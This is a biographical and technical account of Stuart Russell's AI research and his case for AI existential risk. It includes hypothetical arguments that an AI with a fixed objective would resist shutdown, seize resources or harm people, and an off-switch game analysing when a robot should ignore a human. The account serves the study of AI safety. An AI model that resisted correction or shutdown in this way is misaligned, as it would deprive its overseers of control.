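# Stuart Russell: from AI textbook author to existential risk advocate

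## Rational agents and the textbook, 1982 to 2012

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2013 that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the future if it is built the way his field has always built it. People take his warnings seriously partly because he and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Since 1995, students have learned from it the design he now considers dangerous.

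Russell came to AI from physics. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled a conversation at Oxford around 1982 with the physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith, who was translating the 81 grand unified theories of the day into mathematical logic to compare them. After 64 translations, Llewellyn Smith had found only three distinct theories, two of which had no observable consequences. Russell left physics for computer science at Stanford. The group there built expert systems, programs that chain if-then rules supplied by specialists, and its members saw little use for probability. A 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl persuaded Russell, by then a professor at Berkeley, that they were wrong.

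### Rational action

An agent, in Russell's usage, is anything that perceives and acts, which covers a robot, a company and a thermostat. Early AI researchers counted an agent as intelligent if it could produce a plan certain to reach a given goal. Russell thought this too narrow. The real world offers few certainties, and a bare goal leaves out trade-offs: a traveller who wants to reach a place does not want to die on the way. He preferred the economists' definition, on which a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

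EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose a driver has a train to catch. Arriving early is worth 10, arriving just in time 7, and missing the train −50. The motorway gets her there early nine times in ten, but one time in ten a jam makes her miss the train, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The back road always gets her there just in time, for an expected utility of 7, so she should take it. If the chance of a jam fell to 2 percent, the motorway's expected utility would rise to 8.8 and she should switch.

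*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea from Aristotle through the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the twentieth century, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Aristotle had held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted, and this part of the theory never changed. Nothing in the driver's arithmetic checks whether −50 is the right number for a missed train. Russell later used the term "standard model" for the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, and his case against it starts from the lack of any check on the objective.

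### Bounded optimality

Russell's first objection to the definition was that no real machine can meet it. Nobody can maximise expected utility even in chess, which is a tiny, fully visible part of the world with known rules. Computing the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by Russell and the Cornell computer scientist Devika Subramanian, sets out alternative definitions of rationality. Much AI research aimed at what they called calculative rationality, which means eventually returning the choice that would have been right when deliberation began. A chess program with this property finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. It loses on time in a tournament, so it is not the agent that wins the most points.

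Russell came to think that the definition could not be repaired by asking which action is rational for an agent that cannot work out the rational action, because that question has no answer. A designer can sensibly ask instead which program the machine should run to do best on average over the decisions it will face. A machine with finite memory and speed can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do best.

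In symbols, let M be a machine, L<sub>M</sub> the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that it finds itself in environment E. The value of a program l is the utility of the history it brings about, averaged over the environments:

V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(history that l produces on M in E)

The bounded-optimal program is the l in L<sub>M</sub> that maximizes V(l). A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian conceded that they could not yet say which one.

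They could do so for small problems. One of their examples has three decision rules: a quick one that takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, a middling one (5 seconds, 0.5) and a slow one (7 seconds, 0.7). If the machine must act at exactly ten seconds, the best program runs the slow rule alone and yields 0.7. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slow rule averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because its decision is ready only for the last three seconds. Running the quick rule and then the middling one gives the machine a decision worth 0.2 after two seconds and one worth 0.5 after seven, for an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The middling rule alone also averages 0.25. Changing only the deadline therefore changes which program is best. The work was aimed at machines such as an automatic mail sorter, which must read an address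 and route the letter before the next one arrives and jams it.

Bounded optimality replaced a standard that no machine could meet with one that some program on each machine must meet, which is a real improvement in the definition. It gives much less help in finding that program, since trying them all is hopeless for any machine of interest, and Russell and Subramanian went on to define a weaker, asymptotic version that designers could more easily work with. They also suggested that AI as a whole was the study of bounded optimality, adding that the claim might or might not stand the test of time. The utility function U stays outside the agent and defines the problem the designer has to solve, which is important for understanding Russell's later views. Bounded optimality deals with a machine that has too little time to compute, but it does not address what happens when the designer has written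 down the wrong U.

### Choosing what to think about

A machine with limited computing power has to choose which computations are worth the time. Russell's answer, rational metareasoning, treats each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks, and selects the computations expected to improve the machine's final decision fastest.

Chess was his main example. A program can examine billions of lines of play, while a human player seems to examine a few dozen at most. People do not waste thought on how they would win if the opponent made a silly reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make it. Suppose, for illustration, that a program rates its best move at 5 and the runner-up at 4. Looking deeper into the runner-up has a one in four chance of revealing that it is really worth 8, and otherwise changes nothing. The search is then worth 0.25 × (8 − 5) = 0.75, and the program should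 carry it out if using the time would hurt its prospects by less than that. A search that could not lift the runner-up above 5 is worth nothing, even if it improved the program's assessment of the position, because the program would still choose the same move.

Of his contributions from the period, Russell was proudest of this and bounded optimality, and he said that the technique gave very good results in game search. He also liked its generality. Programmers had written separate algorithms for two-player games, games with dice and three-player games, but a machine that estimates the value of its own computations could in principle handle all of them. He was more reserved in his paper with Subramanian. Working out the best thing to think about also takes time and is often harder than the original problem, so practical systems use approximations, and Russell and Subramanian saw no reason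 to believe that these were optimal in any sense.

### The textbook

Russell decided to write a textbook because he could not find these ideas in the existing ones, which covered language processing, search and game playing one after another without connecting them. His lecture notes had grown to about 200 pages. Another motive was his worry that the field might fail while its teachers were still using decade-old books. The market for expert systems had collapsed in the late 1980s, and money and students had become scarce (his own AI course had 25 students in 1990). He first planned to write the book with his Berkeley colleague Robert Wilensky, but the two saw the field too differently. Norvig, a former student of Wilensky's, was far easier to work with. The book came out in late 1994, dated 1995.

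The organising claim of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* was that every branch of AI studies rational agents under some set of assumptions. If the agent can see the whole state of the world, its actions have certain results and nobody else is acting, then deciding rationally reduces to searching for a sequence of steps, which the chapters on search explain how to do. If the results are uncertain, the agent needs probability. Learning lets designers build agents for environments they do not know. In the preface to the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig defined the field as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions, and apologised to specialists who might no longer recognise their own subfields. They also included bounded optimality, describing AI in a late chapter of that edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, as the quest for the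 best agent program on a given architecture.

The book's treatment of probability shows why the unification was useful. Expert systems reasoned from symptoms to diseases, but the chance that a patient with a stiff neck has meningitis changes if there is an epidemic or if the patient has just been in a car crash. The chance that meningitis causes a stiff neck stays the same in both cases, and doctors can estimate it quickly. Probability theory then provides a way to reason from the symptom back to the cause. The book introduced many readers to Pearl's methods for doing this, as well as to utility theory from economics and to operations researchers' models of sequential decisions, which most AI researchers did not know.

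More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition of the textbook by the time the second appeared. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell puts the textbook's adoption at over 1,300 universities in 118 countries, and a later biography, Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*, gives 1,500 in 135.

### Inferring what an agent wants

Everything described so far starts from a utility function that somebody has written down. In reinforcement learning, for example, a machine receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward over time. In 1998 Russell proposed the reverse, inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. He and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published algorithms for the problem in 2000.

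Behaviour is never enough to determine the rewards behind it. Suppose a woman walks past a tea shop every morning to buy coffee. A reward of 10 for coffee and 9 for tea would explain her choice, but so would 10 for coffee and −1,000 for tea. A reward of zero for everything would also explain it, because every choice would then be equally good.

With sequences of actions the freedom is greater still. Give each state s any number Φ(s) you like, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Now add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′. Over a whole run that starts in s<sub>0</sub>, the additions come to

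[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The agent cannot change where it started, so its best behaviour stays exactly as it was, although the reward for any single step may now look quite different.

This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of where the woman will go tomorrow, but it matters a good deal for a machine that is supposed to act for her. On the day the café is shut, a machine using the first reward function would fetch tea, and one using the second would not. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred simple ones under which any departure from the observed behaviour would greatly reduce the reward. That is a reasonable way to pick one answer, but the observations do not show that the answer is right. The method also relies on people choosing well. Russell and Norvig raised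 this problem in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where they noted that the mental processes linking preferences to choices make it hard to infer one from the other, and that people may not have consistent preferences at all.

### "What If We Do Succeed?"

Russell had been asking where AI might lead since his first years at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible*, he traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man at a conference asks a panel of eminent literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the panel has no idea. Russell thought one could ask the leaders of AI much the same question, since they had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. The last section of the 1995 textbook is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell says he and Norvig raised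 the possibility of good and bad outcomes there but reached no firm conclusion.

Russell has been candid about how little he had worked out in 1994. He saw enormous possible benefits, a danger of mass unemployment, and a question about how to control systems smarter than their makers. He could illustrate that last question by asking whether the gorillas' ancestors should have produced humans, but he did not understand well why control would fail. He also pointed out that the comparison was inexact, because gorillas did not design humans on purpose. Much of this comes from what he recalled in 2017, when he was already campaigning. Still, it is consistent with a closing section that reached no conclusion, and he would be unlikely to recall so much uncertainty if he were trying to improve his record.

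In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field did not care to think about the long-term effects of major advances, according to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The later editions of the textbook show how his views changed. In the second edition, he and Norvig added a section on ethics and wrote that if AI was more likely to do harm than good, its researchers had a moral duty to redirect their work. They listed six risks, the first being lost jobs and the last the end of the human race. The third edition (2009) spent three and a half pages on that last risk, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

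Those pages, in a chapter near the end of a very long book, already contain a good part of the later argument. Russell and Norvig named three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software: it might misjudge the state of the world, its designers might give it the wrong utility function, or it might learn unintended behaviour. To illustrate the second, they imagined a machine built to minimise human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the machine's best course is to kill everyone as soon as possible. They also doubted that a fixed utility function could ever be enough, because values change. A very powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they called the third danger, unintended learning, the most serious.

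By 2020 this concern had moved to the first chapter. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that the standard model was probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective. That assumption works for chess, which has a built-in objective, but not for driving. A car with safety as its only goal would stay in the garage, and nobody can easily say in advance how much risk, or how much annoyance to other drivers, a quicker journey is worth. Researchers had been able to tolerate mistakes in the objective because they worked in laboratories and simulations, where they could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Russell and Norvig described some early results on machines that are uncertain what people want, but admitted that almost all the technical material in the new edition still relied on the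 standard model.

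## The turn to public warnings, 2013 to 2017

In November 2013 Russell gave a nontechnical talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He writes in *Human Compatible* that by then he was convinced that the long-term risk from AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and that this was the first time he tried out his ideas in public. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies in some catastrophe, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He picked superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid catastrophe and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible at all. Then he asked the audience to imagine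 that the aliens had sent a message saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought there would be pandemonium, yet hardly anyone was reacting to the prospect of superintelligent machines. He told the audience that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

### The Paris Metro

From 2012 to 2014 Russell held the Blaise Pascal Chair in Paris, a post for eminent foreign scientists, according to O'Reilly Media's biography of him. He joined a choir there as a tenor and learned his parts on the Metro. On the way to one rehearsal he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was, in some sense, "the aggregate quality of human experience", as he put it in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). But a machine would not know what makes human experience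 good. Russell thought this an interesting new way to look at AI and "tucked it away", he told Harry de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*

Writers disagree about when this happened. Quanta Magazine gives 2014, a few months after a neural network startled researchers by teaching itself to play Atari video games. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, whose author also interviewed Russell, places it on "one winter evening in 2014". TeamDay's summary of a later interview gives 2013, but it is much weaker evidence. De Quetteville wrote "nearly 10 years ago" in an undated article that describes General Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces. Carter left the post in November 2021, so the phrase taken literally points to about 2012, but journalists use such phrases loosely. The place, the music and the period of the Paris chair are settled. The most likely year is 2014, though every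 account depends on what Russell remembered years afterwards.

If the episode happened in 2014, Russell was already warning the public before he had the idea. Whenever it happened, it suggested to him what machines should be for, and he later built his proposed remedy on that idea. He does not describe the episode as the moment he saw the danger.

### What changed his mind

Progress in AI partly explains the timing. From about 2011, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, brought major advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, three of the field's most important open problems. When Russell spoke to GiveWell in February 2014, he thought the case for putting off the question of risk was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier.

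Russell also thought the money at stake would make AI extremely difficult to slow down, so he wanted to find out how to control it. A company could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm, and he expected a race to improve and deploy the technology, as had happened with nuclear weapons, with regulators struggling to keep up. In 2017 he cited Bill Gates's remark that solving machine learning would be worth ten Microsofts, or about $4 trillion at the time.

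Faster progress is good news if people know how to control what they are building. Russell's view of control had also changed. In the 1990s he could not say exactly why it would fail, but by the mid-2010s he had an explanation.

### The argument from misstated objectives

The argument begins with the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective. Making the machine more intelligent makes it better at finding ways to achieve the objective but does not change the objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a self-driving car will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

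The next premise is that people cannot write down everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too, because his wish left out the things he took for granted. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the same thought to machines in a 1960 paper that Russell found inspiring. Wiener had seen a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that learned by playing against itself until it could beat Samuel, which showed that a machine can outdo its programmer. Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose should be sure it is the one they really want.

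Greater capability therefore makes a mistake in the objective more harmful. Suppose a town tells a machine to land as much fish as possible. If the catch is x thousand tonnes, the machine's score is x, but the town also cares about having fish next year, so the catch's real value to the town is 10x − x². A machine that can land at most 3 thousand tonnes lands 3, which is worth 21. Upgrading the machine to land 5 raises the value to 25, but at 10 the value falls to zero, and at 12 it is −24. The machine's score rises with every upgrade. Tests on the weaker versions would have given the town no reason to worry, because up to a limit of 5, landing more fish increased both the score and the real value.

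Russell argued that people could not rely on switching off a superintelligent machine, because it would have anticipated this and taken steps to prevent it. It would do so even without a wish to live, because it cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off. It will also tend to acquire resources that help it achieve that objective. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would take over the planet to build more computing machinery. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will not have drives such as self-preservation unless people build them in. Russell answered that these drives arise as subgoals of almost any objective.

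The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection. He thought it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that the machine might well understand this, but replied that it would have no reason to avoid those problems if they concerned something people had left out of its objective. This is a good reply for any machine that optimises a fixed objective. If engineers can build a machine that treats its instructions as a rough guide to what people want, the argument no longer applies to it in this form. Russell also saw this, and he later proposed building such machines.

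By 2019 Russell also had a real-world example. Social media companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and on his account the algorithms learned to change users' opinions, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause, and he conceded that humans had contributed. Even without the claim about fascism, the example illustrates how a plausible objective can leave out something important.

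The 2009 edition of the textbook already contained the idea, but by 2013 Russell regarded it as a fault in how the whole field defined its task. He called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" in the abstract of a 2015 lecture at Cambridge for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

### Going public

According to GiveWell's notes of a conversation in February 2014, Russell expected the effects of powerful AI to be large and "likely positive on balance", but with very high variance. This is consistent with his having spoken three months earlier of the last event in human history. A gamble with a nine in ten chance of an enormous gain can look favourable on average, but nobody should take it before trying to reduce the remaining tenth.

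He thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework for studying the risk. Nobody knew how to write a utility function that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision. Training the machine with rewards didn't solve this, since someone would still have to define when to give the reward. The only available model for teaching an intelligent system to behave reasonably among humans was child-rearing, which is far from perfect and might not apply to machines.

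Russell saw some promise in separating machines that act from machines that only check whether a statement is true. A superintelligent theorem-prover could do harm mainly through people who acted on its results, and it might be able to prove that the design of a more dangerous machine was safe. Experts disagreed, however, on whether anyone could formally define "safe", which is the same problem as specifying the right objective for a machine. He suggested starting small, with a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, then taking a few years to publish a framework and some results before approaching government funders.

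He also explained why so few colleagues were interested. They were busy with nearer problems, many associated the subject with science fiction, and some took any talk of risk as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Russell thought they had the trade-off wrong, because society would tolerate advanced AI only if it seemed safe, as with nuclear power. Reckless deployment would therefore deprive researchers of the benefits they hoped for.

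In April 2014 National Public Radio asked to interview Russell about *Transcendence*, a new film about superintelligent AI. He had not seen it, so he went to a cinema during a stopover in Boston. In the film, activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor played by Johnny Depp. On 19 April the *Huffington Post* published an article, prompted by the film, that Russell had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. The article included Russell's line from Dulwich about the biggest event in human history. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to humanity.

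Hawking's name brought attention, but Russell also needed the support of AI researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories, among them Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Russell, Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey wrote an accompanying list of research priorities, which sorted the long-term problems under four headings: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security against attack, and control (whether people can still correct a system after it starts running). This was a first step towards the framework Russell had found missing a year earlier. Money also came sooner than he had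 expected, when Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research grants that month. The letter's mild wording helps explain why so many researchers signed it, so their signatures are poor evidence that they shared Russell's view of the danger.

### Colleagues' objections

Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also thought the comparison was wrong because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while the field was putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was planning to move the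 human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

The reply is convincing about timing, but it depends on early work being useful. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would take to deflect one, whereas Russell had said in 2014 that no framework existed for studying AI risk. A sceptic could fairly wonder whether anything learned early would apply to the machines eventually built. His best answer was that the early work would consist of building such a framework.

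In 2016 a panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published a report on what AI might do for a typical North American city by 2030. The panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell said that if this was the official position of the AI community, "they should all just resign". He compared the panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He pointed out, correctly, that the panel had given no argument for its claim, and said he could not imagine what evidence would show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He attributed the sentence to tribalism. He read it as a denial that human-level AI was possible, which goes somewhat beyond its wording, since the panel had written of a race of robots and had said "probably".

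He liked to compare such statements with the history of nuclear physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell concluded that an expert's confidence that something is impossible is a poor basis for safety, though he did not expect AI to advance as suddenly, because it needed more than one breakthrough.

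In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, sent a one-question survey to 193 leading researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought AI would achieve it.

| Answer | Share of the 80 respondents |
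|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 percent of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about when superintelligence would arrive. A researcher who expects it in forty years may still be very worried about it, and Bostrom's argument had never depended on its being close. They cited an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level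 AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. Etzioni's poll is reasonable evidence that leading researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was decades away, but three quarters of those who answered expected it eventually, and he had not asked them whether it would be dangerous.

Etzioni had also accused Musk and Hawking of Luddism, and complained that pessimists ignored AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction. Neglect of safety had already led to accidents that held back nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

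Russell said in 2017 that he kept asking himself whether he had made a mistake, but that none of the arguments he had heard for ignoring the problem were sound. He thought their flaws were so simple that the arguments must come from defensiveness. Some did have simple flaws, such as the argument that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. But attributing a colleague's view to defensiveness does not refute it, and Ng's doubt about whether early work would help deserved a more patient answer than it got.

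### Autonomous weapons

Russell's first international campaign concerned autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human decision. The danger has little to do with the control problem, because such a weapon can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its owner wants. In the GiveWell conversation, Russell said that fully autonomous weapons needed only a combination of a few existing technologies and would be easier to build than a drone ambulance. American policy required a human operator to authorise each strike, but engineers could easily modify the drones of the time to hunt people by programmed criteria. He thought a treaty was still possible because military thinkers were divided on whether such weapons were worth having.

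He took the issue to a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2015, according to *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), an interview in *Science*. That July, he and more than a thousand other AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so if any major power went ahead with them, they would become cheap and common and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Unlike the January letter, this one called on governments to prohibit something.

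Two years later Russell made a film, *Slaughterbots*, with the Future of Life Institute. Danny Fortson, who interviewed him, described its swarms of palm-sized drones, each carrying an explosive charge, hunting down student protesters and members of Congress. Russell presented the film in November 2017 at a UN meeting in Geneva on conventional weapons. He disliked how the press treated AI risk, and would give Fortson an interview only with a promise to leave out pictures of the Terminator. *Slaughterbots* is frightening too, but people choose the victims, and the machines have no will of their own.

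Governments were slow to regulate autonomous weapons. A UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for them, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The article reported that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. It also reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia, too, has resisted binding rules.

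## A machine that is unsure what people want, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley to work out how to build AI that is good for people without anyone having to write down the right objective first. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for its first five years, and later grants came to more than $12 million. Its members include the Berkeley roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. It also has psychologists, because a machine that learns from human behaviour needs a good account of how people behave.

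*Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, sets out the approach as three principles for designers. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them should ultimately come from what people do. Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future.

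Russell's approach depends mostly on the machine's uncertainty about its objective. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he found it strange that AI researchers had spent over twenty years on uncertainty about facts and sensors but had almost completely neglected uncertainty about the objective. One reason may be that it makes no difference in the usual textbook problems. A machine that is unsure which of two reward functions is right does best by maximising their average, exactly as if the average were its fixed objective. The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more about the objective as it acts, for instance from a person whose actions reveal it.

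### Assistance games

The mathematical version came before the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, defined a game between a human and a robot. He now calls such models assistance games. The paper built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from how they behave. With that method alone, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning could end up with the goal of getting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the owner makes coffee as efficiently as possible, without stopping to show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

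In the game, the human and the robot each choose an action at every step, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are the two actions, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities after each human action, raising those under which the action was likely:

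P(θ | a<sup>H</sup>) ∝ P(a<sup>H</sup> | θ) × P(θ)

The human does not need to be able to write θ down. Russell compared this to how English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to state the acoustic rule.

Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching. Suppose a woman makes two office items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes a much larger batch: 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

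For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These are equal when θ = 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone ignoring the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation on a grid, where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. In one example of expert demonstration, the simulated human steered straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. When teaching, the simulated human also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, teaching did better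 than expert demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot missed because it didn't know the true preferences. Because the human was simulated, the experiment doesn't show that real people would teach well.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the limits of watching an expert more precisely. Suppose a robot gives even odds that its guest drinks only coffee or is equally happy with coffee or tea. If the guest takes coffee, the robot should raise the probability of the coffee-only type to just 2/3, because the easy-going type takes coffee half the time. The paper proves that such a ceiling on the robot's confidence arises whenever every action that is best under one goal is also best under another, even if the human is perfectly rational. It also works out when a single round is enough to reach the best outcome of the full game, if the human acts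 so as to be understood and the robot reads the action that way.

### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell had argued that a machine with a fixed objective would prevent people from doing this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell also co-wrote, examines what a machine would do if it were unsure of the objective. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch.

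Suppose the robot puts a probability of 0.7 on the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.3 on its being worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

A human who always judges correctly stops the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise, so the robot never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

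Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

Deferring is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 1, only while e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 0.5, and the robot should ignore her.

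A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − e), which is never more than 10. If it is certain that the action is worth −20, it can switch itself off for 0, while deferring yields −20e. Not deferring is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off.

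The result doesn't justify making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with hardly any idea what people want cannot pick a sensible action to propose. The problem gets worse the more actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended that the robot's uncertainty match the real uncertainty, which is sound advice but hard to follow.

### Would machines resist being switched off?

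The off-switch game addresses a problem that Yann LeCun still did not think machines would have. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate others. LeCun and Russell then debated the question on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

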